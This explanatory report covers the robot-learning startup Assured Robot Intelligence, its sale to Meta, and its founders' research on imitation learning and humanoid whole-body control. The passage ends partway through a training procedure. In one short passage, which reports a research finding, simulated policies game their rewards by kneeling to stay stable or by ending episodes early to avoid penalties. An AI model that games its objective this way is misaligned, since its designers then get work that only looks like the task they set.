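# Assured Robot Intelligence's technology and its founders' robot-learning research

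## What does it take for a robot to learn a physical task?

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was a San Diego startup that developed AI models for robots until Meta bought it on 1 May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026), ARI's single-page website did not describe its software. The main evidence about its approach is therefore the research that its founders, Lerrel Pinto of New York University and Xiaolong Wang of the University of California San Diego, published outside the company.

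The founders work on robot learning, in which engineers write a training procedure instead of programming the robot's movements. To clear a cup from a table, a humanoid robot must walk over, reach out, grip the cup without crushing or tipping it, and carry it to the sink. A factory arm can repeat one fixed path for years because the part always arrives in the same place. But the cup may be full, made of paper, or half hidden behind a bottle, and no programmer can write a rule for every case.

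### From sensing to movement

Researchers instead train a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement command. Its input usually includes camera images and proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints, orientation and motion. Its output must cover the robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, usually one per joint. In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid policy whose commands contain 34 numbers, with 32 for the body and one for each of two grippers.

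Their robot runs a typical control loop. About ten times a second, the policy reads the cameras and joint positions and issues a command for the whole body. A smaller controller converts that command into target joint positions about fifty times a second, and a simple feedback rule then drives each motor according to how far its joint is from the target and how fast it is moving. As the arm moves, the cup shifts in the camera image, and the policy uses the new image for its next command. Stretching out an arm shifts the robot's weight, so even reaching for a cup requires whole-body control, which means coordinating the legs, torso and arms to move as intended without falling.

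How much the policy needs each input has to be tested. When Hu and colleagues withheld the joint positions, performance fell only slightly. When they also switched from absolute joint targets to relative changes, the robot drifted into situations unlike its training data and failed completely.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations; its basic form is called behaviour cloning. A person makes the robot clear the cup, and the recording gives pairs of an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the person chose at that moment. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared difference between predicted and demonstrated action:

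$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the policy's prediction and $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. If the person turned the elbow by 2 degrees and the policy predicts 5, that joint adds 9 to the sum.

The squared loss has a known flaw. If half the demonstrations reach round the left of a bottle and half round the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the bottle. Many current policies therefore learn a probability distribution over actions and sample from it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the general objective, which is to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions; the squared loss is the special case in which the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread. (The policies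 they trained showed little of this left-or-right splitting in practice, so the flaw may matter less often than the bottle suggests.)

A low loss also does not guarantee a working robot. Hu and colleagues compared two policies with nearly the same squared error on held-out demonstrations. One averaged 91% progress through its tasks and the other 60%.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrated actions. It trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, states the usual objective as the expected discounted return:

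$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, the last step is $T$, and the discount $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for a cup in the sink is worth about 0.61 if it comes after 50 steps and 0.13 after 200, so a faster policy scores higher. The hard part is choosing the reward, because a robot that earns a point whenever the table is empty can earn it by sweeping the cup onto the floor. Imitation avoids that problem, and *LeRobot* also credits it with less risky exploration, but it needs a person who can do the task and record it.

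Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so researchers mostly run it in a physics simulator. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy there and then running it on a physical robot. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, attribute the resulting loss of performance to several causes: the simulated robot is too simple, real surroundings vary more than any model of them, and simulators handle contact forces and soft surfaces badly. This is why simulation was useful for teaching robots to walk long before it was useful for teaching them to use their hands. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, observed that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

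His view that simulation is notoriously unreliable for handling objects is somewhat out of date. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes Nvidia software that trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel and models cables, cloth and many-jointed hands. MicroAGI, a company, uses it to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables.

### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. Suppose clearing the cup takes 100 steps, the policy has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is then $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance of finishing rises to about 90%, but it falls back to about 37% if the task is also ten times as long.

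The simple model is too optimistic because real steps are not independent. If the hand drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains, and the next prediction will probably be worse. The model is also too pessimistic, since a robot that misses the cup can often try again. And a movement command is usually off by some amount rather than simply right or wrong, so the outcome depends heavily on whether later movements reduce the error or increase it.

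With a finite set of states, a robot's shortfall against the demonstrator it imitates can grow with the square of the number of steps, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls error compounding. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as joint angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task for broad classes of learning algorithms, and that even arbitrarily long demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore argues for changing how robots execute actions and how people collect demonstrations, because a better training procedure alone cannot remove the problem.

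These are worst cases, though. Lazzati and colleagues construct an example in which the error grows as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, but note that the growth falls to roughly $H^2$ when a robot moves almost exactly to the position it is commanded to. An arm reaching through empty air is presumably close to that milder case, but an arm pushing against a cup may not be.

The standard remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of commands from one observation and the robot executes several of them before the next observation. Lazzati and colleagues tested it on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and the average success rate rose from 68.9% to 89.2%. In their experiments, a policy that issued one command at a time, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, reached 94.0%. This counts against the obvious explanation that chunking helps because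 fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong.

They think this happens because less error has built up in the older observation, so it looks more like the demonstrations. People also pause, for instance after taking hold of a drawer handle, and a policy given only the current image has no way to measure how long the pause has lasted. On a second set of tasks, the delayed policy did worse than chunking. They attribute this to the way chunking combines predictions made from several delays.

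Another remedy is to split the task into walking, grasping, carrying and placing, and train a shorter behaviour for each. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that these sequences often fail even when each behaviour works alone, because one behaviour can spoil the conditions for the next. For example, a robot that grips the cup by the rim may be able to lift it but not set it down in a rack.

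### Where the data comes from

All of this takes recordings, and robotics has few of them. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and finds no comparable public stock of robot data. People wrote that text for their own reasons over many years. A robot's training data has to pair its sensor readings with the commands that moved its motors, and hardly anyone had a reason to save such records.

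Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, compared the amounts of training data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. The second figure is out of date, since *GEN-1*, which the robotics company Generalist released in April 2026, learned from over half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. The gap is still more than a thousandfold, and GEN-1's recordings come from people wearing sensors, not from robots. Time is also a crude measure, because an hour of folding the same box teaches less than an hour in an unfamiliar kitchen.

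Robot data comes from four sources: the robot's own trials, teleoperation, simulation and recordings of people.

A robot's own trials record its physical contact with real objects, including its failures. Billard and colleagues warn that collecting enough trials from scratch would destroy too many robots. Using robots already doing commercial work avoids some of that damage. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years from machines that sort parcels, though sorting parcels is limited training for a robot that must handle cups.

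In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, often to record demonstrations. The data fits the robot exactly because the robot itself performed the movements. But according to Potter, every hour of teleoperation occupies both a robot and a person, operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and only a fraction of the recordings is useful.

To train a humanoid, Hu and colleagues put the operator in a motion-capture suit, but a person's limbs differ from the robot's in length and range of motion. Roboticists call such differences in shape, sensing and movement, between a person and a robot or between two robots, the embodiment gap. Retargeting partly closes this gap by converting the person's recorded motion into joint positions that the robot can reach. Policies trained on the retargeted joint positions averaged 88% task progress, compared with 75% for policies trained on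 a standard description of the human body's motion.

Simulation can produce as much data as the computers allow, but with the errors in contact and friction already described. Recordings of people are plentiful and cheap. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. Researchers especially want egocentric video, recorded from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, because it shows hands and objects roughly as a robot's head camera would. But video contains no motor commands, and a five-fingered hand differs from a gripper, so researchers must still bridge the embodiment gap.

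Sources disagree about whether data is still the main obstacle. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, declared that robotics was no longer limited by data, citing 270,000 hours of it. The following July, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi (2026) wrote that scarce data had been the main limit on scaling robot policies. In November, *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, still described data as a bottleneck because many models had seen too few kinds of setting. These positions are partly compatible, since a company with a vast private collection may well have enough hours while most of the field does not, and a large number of hours does not guarantee variety.

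### Foundation models for robots

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This approach appeals to robot developers because they need the expensive recordings only for what the model can't learn from broad data. The most common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. According to Billard and colleagues, developers take a model already trained on images and text, write robot movements as additional tokens, and continue training on a mixture of image-text and robot data. The model can already connect the word "cup" with what a cup looks like, but it still has to learn how to move towards one.

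Hu and colleagues measured how much earlier training on robots contributes. They adapted $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model trained on fixed and wheeled two-armed robots, to a humanoid. It averaged 91% progress over four tasks. The same architecture reached 60% when pretrained only on images and text, and 42% when started from random values. Each policy had only five attempts per task, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gaps are wide. The policy without robot pretraining gripped less well and rarely recovered from a failed grasp. Training on robots without legs therefore carried over to a legged robot, including the ability to retry after a failure, which the 37% calculation doesn't account for.

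Several models released in 2026 extend this division of labour. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned first from 100,000 hours of manipulation recorded without a robot, then from a smaller dataset that included 7,200 hours of robot data on jobs such as tidying a sofa in real homes. Generalist adapted GEN-1 to each new task with about one hour of robot data. GEN-1 averaged 99% success on a group of tasks that included folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% without pretraining. Generalist says the model did not reach that level on some tasks it tried.

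Nvidia's GR00T 2, which Docca presents, adds elements of a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, such as whether a cup will lift or tip over when the hand closes at a given spot. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 71% of the time on average across 50 tasks, and with five demonstrations, 95%. Nvidia also tested it zero-shot, the term for using a model on a new task, object or place without further training on it. With no demonstrations of the tasks, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 at least once, a lenient measure because a single success in many attempts counts.

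Robots fail more easily in kitchens than on test benches. In March 2026, Agia reported that vision-language-action models were still highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, the lighting, and even the wording of the instruction. A policy that reliably clears a white mug at noon may fail to pick up a glass one in the evening, and its designers may be unable to predict the failure.

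## What did Assured Robot Intelligence build, and what is on the public record?

Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang founded ARI in May 2025 to pursue "physical AGI", the company's name for a general-purpose AI agent that can act in the physical world. They sold it a year later and had told the public almost nothing about its technology. The surviving evidence is news coverage of the sale, some short statements by people with a stake in it, and a few job advertisements. The advertisements contain most of the technical detail.

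### The company and its sale

ARI had about 20 employees, by Wang's count, when Meta bought it. They worked mainly in San Diego and New York, according to Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the deal closed on 1 May 2026. Meta did not disclose the price.

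Pinto was chief executive, according to Index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts* and Humanoid.guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*. Both pages draw on the same *Business Insider* report, so they count as one source. *Business Insider* also reported that the company was founded in May 2025, which fits Wang's remark at the sale that he and his colleagues had started a year earlier.

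AIX Ventures, a firm that funds young AI companies, led the group of investors that provided ARI's early money. AIX, whose second fund holds $202 million, was the first institution to commit, when ARI was founded. Chowdhry's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta To Help Build The Future* mentions the other investors but gives no names or amounts. ARI's budget is therefore unknown, which matters for judging its technology because robots, computing and data collection are expensive.

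The whole team moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division, to work with Meta Robotics Studio, which Meta had set up the year before to develop humanoid technology. (Meta has since built a prototype humanoid with the Chinese company Fourier, according to The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*.)

### How each party described the work

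Humanoid.guide's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence for humanoid push* quotes ARI second-hand as developing AI to help robots operate in "high value labor markets". The phrase could mean well-paid jobs, or badly paid jobs that millions of people do.

Nick Crance, a partner at AIX, told *Business Insider* that ARI focused on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, or what robots do with their hands. Waters (2026) wrote in *Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* that ARI was developing foundation models for humanoids, including systems for physical tasks such as household work. Meta's spokesperson said that ARI's technology would help robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors".

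All three descriptions could fit one company, since a humanoid that does housework needs good hands and has to share rooms with people. But each calls for a different test. A test of Crance's description would be something like having the robot plug in a cable to within a millimetre. A test of Waters's would count the chores the robot finished in a series of unfamiliar kitchens. A test of Meta's would need a person in the kitchen with the robot, perhaps reaching for the same cup.

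Meta's description is the hardest to match with the rest of the public record. Predicting what a nearby person will do is a separate problem from handling objects. Crance did not mention it, and it does not appear in ARI's job advertisements. Meta may have meant only that ARI's models learned from recordings of people.

Meta also said it wanted the team to deliver better models for robot control, self-learning and whole-body humanoid control. SiliconANGLE describes self-learning as training by trial and error, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. These were plans for the team's work at Meta, and they do not show that ARI had already built any of it. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026) went further, reporting that Meta hoped the purchase would solve whole-body control, so that a robot could balance, walk and use its hands at once. That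 would be a large advance, and nobody has offered evidence that ARI was close to it.

Only Wang mentioned customers. In his post announcing the sale, he said "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments" had convinced the company that it needed to train a general-purpose agent. He named no customer, robot or site, so a deployment could have been anything from a week's trial with an engineer present to months of unattended work. Waters judged that Meta was buying expertise more than a finished robot product, which is compatible with customer trials but not with a mature business.

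### What the job advertisements show

The earliest dated job advertisement that is probably the company's is ARI's *Software Development Engineer (Robotics)* (2025), posted on 3 June, about a month after the founding. The employer is listed only as "ARI", in San Diego, so it could be another firm with the same initials. The job was to build web and headset interfaces for controlling robots over a live connection and for logging the video and sensor readings they sent back. The listed platforms included visionOS, the operating system of Apple's headset.

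Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) also advertised for a senior engineer to work on teleoperation, under the title *XR Application Engineer* (XR, or extended reality, covers virtual and augmented reality). The ad described a system in which the operator wears a headset, sees live stereoscopic video from the robot, and sends movement commands back. The display also had to show the robot's joint positions and its contacts with objects. ARI wanted the software to run on headsets from several makers and to work over an uneven network connection.

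Delay is a serious problem in such a system. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late while the robot's hand is moving at half a metre per second, the hand is 10 centimetres beyond where the operator sees it. ARI asked for experience in reducing this kind of lag and called some of the situations safety-critical.

SiliconANGLE reported that Wang had given a talk in 2025 about a system from his university group in which a humanoid's cameras turn with the operator's head. That system closely resembles ARI's, but ARI never said whether it used the university's software.

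The third kind of job was recording human movement, and ARI mentioned no robot in it. In Assured Robot Intelligence's *Robot Trainer* (2026), posted on 9 January, the company offered contractors $25 an hour to wear a virtual-reality headset while they cooked, cleaned and handled objects. They had to follow set protocols, meet daily and weekly quotas, and upload their recordings every day. ARI described itself there as an early-stage company that collected human motion data to train robots, and it listed a New York opening with the same description. The recording location is unclear, because ARI listed the job as on-site in San Diego but also required a "reliable home setup" with a stable internet connection.

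ARI did not say what the headsets recorded. Many headsets can track the wearer's head and hands, and some can also save first-person video. This matters for training because hand positions alone show how a person moved, but a policy that works from camera images also has to learn which movements to make in response to those images.

At $25 an hour, 10,000 hours of recordings would cost roughly $250,000 in wages, and the half a million hours behind Generalist's GEN-1 would cost roughly $12.5 million. Ten contractors who each recorded six hours a day, five days a week, would produce about 15,000 hours in a year. ARI did not publish how many contractors it used or how many hours they recorded. A company of its size could plausibly have collected thousands of hours this way, but hundreds of thousands is much less plausible. ARI was apparently still recruiting shortly before the sale, since a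 Snagajob listing for *Robot Trainer*, dated 4 March 2026, has the same text but doesn't name the employer.

The advertisements prove only that ARI wanted to hire people. But ARI had little reason to mislead applicants about the work, whereas its founders, investor and buyer all had reasons to make the company sound valuable. The advertisements also agree with the one technical claim in Wang's post, that progress would come from learning directly from human experience and "not teleoperation alone", since ARI was hiring for both. They fit what he said about deployments less clearly. If ARI's robots did work at customers' sites, remote operators may have controlled them some of the time, but no public source confirms or rules this out.

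Apart from the advertisements, the public record contains very little. Searches turn up no paper published under ARI's name, no released model, no demonstration and no named customer. Patents may still add something, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing. Anything ARI filed in its first weeks would have become public only around November 2026.

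Without any of these, there is no way to tell which robots ARI's models controlled, how often they succeeded, or whether they could do a task zero-shot. Even the basic training method is uncertain. Headset recordings suggest imitation learning, but researchers also use recorded human motion as a target for reinforcement learning in simulation. The founders' university results can't be assumed to apply to ARI's robots. For example, eFlesh, a 3D-printed touch sensor, came from Pinto's group at New York University (NYU), and its results don't show how well an ARI robot could feel what it was holding.

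### The founders before ARI

Pinto and Wang both earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon University, where they worked with the computer scientist Abhinav Gupta. Pinto's early research dealt with the shortage of robot data. In a 2016 paper that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR lists among Pinto's main publications, he and Gupta had a robot attempt 50,000 grasps over 700 hours and learn from which ones worked. This method is slow, at about 70 attempts an hour, but nobody has to demonstrate the task.

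Pinto joined NYU in September 2020 after postdoctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Org's *Lerrel Pinto*. His group there worked on learning from large datasets, reinforcement learning and affordable robots with open designs. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review (*Lerrel Pinto*) that he wanted home robots to do chores and help care for elderly people, and he proposed that robots should collect their own training data as they learned. ARI's advertisements three years later instead offered people hourly pay to collect it. Accounts of the sale differ on whether he was still at NYU by then. *Business Insider* called him a professor there, while Waters wrote that he had previously taught there.

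Pinto also co-founded Fauna Robotics, a New York humanoid company that told job applicants its mission was to build advanced robots for the home. He left in 2025, the year he started ARI. Fauna introduced its robot, Sprout, early in 2026, and Amazon bought the company in March, just under two months after the launch. Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) reports that Sprout can dance, pick up toys and go for a stroll, but the accompanying photograph of its dexterity, taken in January, shows it under remote control. Because Pinto left before the launch, Sprout is weak evidence of his later work and no evidence of ARI's.

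Wang earned a master's degree at Sun Yat-sen University in China and finished his doctorate in 2019, according to The Org's page *Xiaolong Wang*. He then worked at Berkeley with the computer-vision researchers Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell, and joined the University of California San Diego in 2020, according to the university's *Faculty Profiles*. He was also a researcher at Nvidia. News reports do not give dates for that job, but his 2025 publications include work with Jan Kautz, a research leader there.

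Wang had links to Meta well before the sale. He had interned there when it was still called Facebook, and had held one of its research fellowships. His publication list also includes a 2025 paper on world models for humanoids written with Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and Pinto's colleague at NYU. These connections may help explain why Meta wanted a company that had shown so little publicly.

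The same list contains three 2021 papers that Pinto and Wang worked on together, four years before ARI. In *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, they and their co-authors trained a robot hand on demonstrations that recorded what happened but not the motor commands. Training a robot on recordings of people presents the same difficulty. A second paper matched states between differently built robots, an early approach to the embodiment gap, and the third let a policy keep adapting after deployment without a reward. So the founders had been interested in ARI's central problem for years, although the 2021 methods are weak evidence of what the company was running in 2026.

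Xuxin Cheng, one of Wang's doctoral students, worked on much of the group's humanoid research. Bloomberg Law, Quartz and Waters name only Pinto and Wang as ARI's founders, and whether Cheng was a third is unconfirmed. Cheng's personal page, which is now out of date, lists a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon under the roboticist Deepak Pathak and earlier work at Berkeley, where Cheng helped train a two-legged robot to walk by reinforcement learning. In San Diego in 2024, Cheng was joint first author of *Open-TeleVision*, on steering a robot through a headset, and *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*. In 2025, the year Wang started ARI, Cheng and Wang published two more papers on whole-body control, *Mobile-TeleVision* and *AMO*.

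## How did the founders teach humanoids to control their whole bodies?

Wang worked on six papers about whole-body control between February 2024 and June 2025, five of them with Xuxin Cheng. Pinto contributed an earlier training method that some humanoid controllers still use. The last two of Wang's six papers appeared within weeks of ARI's founding, so they show what its founders knew how to do at that point, but not what software ARI's robots ran.

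### Why human movement does not fit a robot

A standing robot falls unless its centre of mass stays roughly above its feet, and every arm movement shifts that centre. If the arms make up 8 kg of a 51.5 kg robot and both reach half a metre forward, the centre of mass moves forward by $8 \times 0.5 / 51.5$, or nearly 8 centimetres. The legs and waist have to compensate while the arms are still moving. Walking is harder because one foot is often off the ground.

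Engineers can calculate the compensation from a mathematical model of the robot, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (*AMO*, 2025) considered this impractical to do in real time for all 29 joints of a humanoid, because it needs a very precise model and a lot of computing power.

The alternative, called motion tracking, is to train a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation to imitate recordings of people. At each moment the policy receives the person's recorded pose, and its reward increases as the robot gets closer to that pose. Motion-capture libraries already contain many hours of walking, dancing and sport, so researchers don't have to design a separate reward for each skill.

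However, the recordings fit a robot badly. *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compared the Unitree H1, a robot about as tall as a man, with the animated characters that computer-graphics researchers had used to develop motion tracking. The H1 had 19 degrees of freedom, while one character had 69. The characters' joints also often pulled towards their targets about ten times as hard as real motors could.

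Retargeting makes the recorded poses reachable but loses detail. For example, the H1's elbow turns about a single axis, so any other elbow rotation in the recording is lost. A pose the joints can reach may still need more force than the motors can produce, or tip the robot over.

A physical robot also has less information than an animated character. It can measure its joint angles, its tilt and how fast it is turning, but it cannot directly measure its forward speed or its body's height above the floor.

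### Copying the arms but not the legs

Cheng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by copying only the upper body, a method they called ExBody. Their policy received the robot's proprioception and two sets of targets. The first set gave the angles of nine upper-body joints and the positions of the shoulders, elbows and hands. The second gave the whole robot's velocity, orientation and height. These came from the recording during training and could come from a joystick afterwards. The policy output a target position for each of the 19 joints and could place the feet wherever necessary.

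They trained it in one stage of reinforcement learning on simulated rough ground, using 780 clips lasting 3.7 hours in total. Most of the clips (546) showed walking.

Each tracking term in the reward has the form $w\exp(-k \times \text{error})$, where $w$ is the most the term can pay and $k$ sets how quickly the payment falls as the error grows. For velocity, Cheng and colleagues used:

$$r_v = 6\exp(-4\,|v_{\text{ref}} - v|)$$

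If the command is to walk at 1 metre per second, a robot that walks at 0.9 has an error of 0.1 and earns $6e^{-0.4} \approx 4.0$ at that step. At 0.5 metres per second it earns $6e^{-2} \approx 0.8$, and standing still it earns only about 0.1. Speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4, while speeding up from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 2.0, so the formula mostly rewards precision. It also limits the effect of a clip the robot cannot follow, because the robot can lose at most 6 on this term. The term for the arm joints, $3\exp(-0.7 \times \text{error})$, is more forgiving. An error of 0.5 radians still earns about 2.1 of the possible 3.

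A sum of such terms can reward the wrong behaviour. When the researchers replaced the recorded movement commands with random ones, the policy made the robot kneel right away and ignore the commands, because kneeling is stable. In another version, every attempt began from the same default pose, and the policy learned to end attempts almost immediately to avoid penalties. Starting each attempt at a random moment in a recording prevented this.

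The researchers also tested whether freeing the legs had helped. In simulation, a policy trained to copy the whole body stayed up for about 21% less time and earned 23% less reward for velocity than the policy with free legs. The robot often took several steps to steady itself where the person in the recording took one.

On the physical H1, they measured only how much the body tilted during 14 ten-second tests. The tilt averaged 0.051 radians (2.9 degrees), compared with 0.087 (5.0 degrees) for a version that was also rewarded for movements a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. A robot could score well on this measure of steadiness while copying the arm movements badly. They also showed the robot walking on grass and gravel and dancing with a person. They reported that retargeting had changed some motions and that falls could break parts of the robot.

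### Training with facts the robot cannot measure

A simulator provides the robot's exact speed, the friction under its feet and the strength of its motors. Privileged training gives such information to a helper network but not to the policy that will run on the robot.

Pinto and four co-authors had used one form of this idea in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, so that training can favour actions that turn out better than expected. Only the actor has to run on the robot, so the researchers gave the critic the simulator's full description of the scene and gave the actor only camera images. They reported that this improved performance and let them transfer more complex object-handling behaviours to physical robots.

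Their experiments did not show that the method can handle hidden information. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each of their images showed practically the whole workspace, unobstructed. The actor could in principle have worked out everything the critic knew. A walking robot has a harder problem because no single reading of its sensors gives its speed.

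Wang's group used a different form, teacher-student training, in *ExBody2* (Ji, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning first trains a teacher policy in simulation, where it has access to the privileged facts. A second policy, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from what a physical robot can measure, using the same squared loss as behaviour cloning.

With plain behaviour cloning, small errors would compound, so Ji and colleagues used a procedure called DAgger. The student controls the simulated robot, and at every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. The training data then includes the student's mistakes and the teacher's corrections. A simulated teacher can easily label millions of states, but this would be exhausting for a person.

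To make up for the missing facts, the student receives the last ten sets of sensor readings, which cover about a fifth of a second, and can estimate from them how the robot is moving. This history reduced its velocity error in simulation from 0.42 to 0.29 metres per second. A history of 100 sets of readings was worse.

(The paper also reports a test without the teacher, but its seven error figures are identical to those of a different baseline, so they may be a copying mistake.)

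### Separating the pose from the journey

ExBody2 tracked the legs as well as the arms, on the smaller Unitree G1. Its inputs included the angles of 23 joints, the positions of 12 points on the body, and the target velocity, orientation and height. It output 23 target joint positions 50 times a second.

Ji and colleagues mainly changed how the controller measured position. Some earlier controllers compared the robot's hands and feet with fixed points in the room. If such a robot lags 20 centimetres behind the recording, its targets are all 20 centimetres ahead, and it may distort its pose or stumble trying to reach them. Their controller instead measured points on the body relative to the robot and had a separate target for velocity, so a robot that lags can still hold the right pose.

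The drawback is that the robot may end up in the wrong place. If a velocity error of 0.29 metres per second always pointed the same way, the robot would be almost 1.5 metres off after five seconds. Real errors partly cancel, and drifting hardly matters in a dance, but a robot that has to stop in front of a sink needs something else to correct its position.

They also selected the training data automatically. The full Carnegie Mellon motion-capture library contains 1,919 sequences, including some the robot cannot perform, such as somersaults. The researchers trained a first policy on every sequence, then scored each one by how badly the robot's legs tracked it under that policy. They dropped the worst sequences and continued training on the rest. A moderate cut-off worked best, because a strict one left mostly simple motions and a loose one kept impossible ones.

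In a separate test, a policy trained on 250 hand-picked sequences had a joint error of 0.142 radians on a library it had not trained on, compared with 0.178 for a policy trained on the full 1,919 sequences. For this method, at least, adding motions that the robot could not perform made the policy less accurate.

ExBody2's average joint error on the physical G1 was 0.107 radians, or about 6 degrees. The group's own version of OmniH2O, a controller from other researchers, had an error of 0.140, and the original ExBody had 0.218. The comparison with ExBody is uneven because ExBody was not designed to copy leg movements. For the upper body alone, the errors were much closer, at 0.109 for ExBody2 and 0.122 for ExBody.

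Further training on one type of motion made the policy more precise. On easy motions, the joint error in simulation fell from 0.104 to 0.077 radians. But each specialized policy covered only its own type of motion, and the researchers had no way to combine several into one policy that could switch smoothly between types.

### One controller for several kinds of command

A person can control a humanoid with a joystick, which sends a walking speed, or a headset, which sends the positions of the head and hands. Another program may send joint angles instead. Most controllers accept only one of these kinds of command. *HOVER* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia-led paper that Wang co-authored, presents a controller designed to accept all three and tests it on the 19-joint H1.

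They first trained a teacher, which had full information, to track a large library of human motion. They then gave a student the same kinds of target, but hid a random selection of them in each training attempt. In one attempt the student might have had only the hand positions, and in another the joint angles of the upper body and a walking speed. As in ExBody2, the student learned through DAgger to reproduce the teacher's actions, here from its last 25 sets of sensor readings. The result was a single policy that supported more than 15 kinds of command and always output 19 target joint positions.

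He and colleagues compared HOVER with specialist controllers, each trained by reinforcement learning for one kind of command. With ExBody's commands, HOVER's upper-body joint error in simulation was 0.148 radians, compared with 0.166 for the specialist. When tracking only the head and hands, HOVER had an average position error of 128 millimetres, compared with the specialist's 149. HOVER did not beat the specialists on every measure, but it did better on at least 7 of 12 in each of the four main comparisons and fell about as often as they did.

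The researchers suggest that skills such as balance carry over from one kind of command to another. Their results don't establish this, because HOVER learned from a teacher and the specialists did not. A policy trained on the same mixture of commands by reinforcement learning alone did worse than HOVER on all 32 comparisons, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the teacher. The researchers did not report results for a specialist that learned from the same teacher, which would have settled the question.

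On the physical H1, the researchers measured errors only for 20 standing motions. HOVER's position errors were about 50 millimetres, 2 to 4 millimetres smaller than the specialists'. The robot also walked and turned while the researchers abruptly switched its commands, but they reported no errors for this test. A person still had to choose which kind of command to use.

### Bending and reaching

People in motion-capture libraries mostly walk and gesture. They seldom bend forward at the waist with their arms out, which a robot must do to pick something up off the floor. A controller that learns only from these recordings is weak at such movements. Li and colleagues found that ExBody2 could bend forward by about 0.46 radians (27 degrees) and barely twist its torso.

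Wang and Cheng's other approach was to separate the upper and lower body again, as they and their colleagues did in *Mobile-TeleVision*, posted in December 2024. Their later paper on GMT, a motion-tracking controller, describes this separation as a compromise between expressive movement and balance. AMO kept the separation and added a way to produce the missing training data.

The system takes a walking speed and target positions for the head and both wrists, which can come from an operator's headset. A geometric calculation converts the target positions into angles for the arms and head, plus a desired tilt and height for the torso. A learned policy then moves the legs and waist to achieve that tilt and height.

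Li and colleagues trained the lower-body policy in three stages:

1. They combined recorded arm movements with random torso commands. For each combination, an optimisation program searched for leg and waist angles that gave the desired torso position while keeping the robot balanced on both feet. A small network learned to reproduce these solutions almost instantly.
2. Reinforcement learning trained a teacher that received the network's suggested angles and the simulator's privileged facts.
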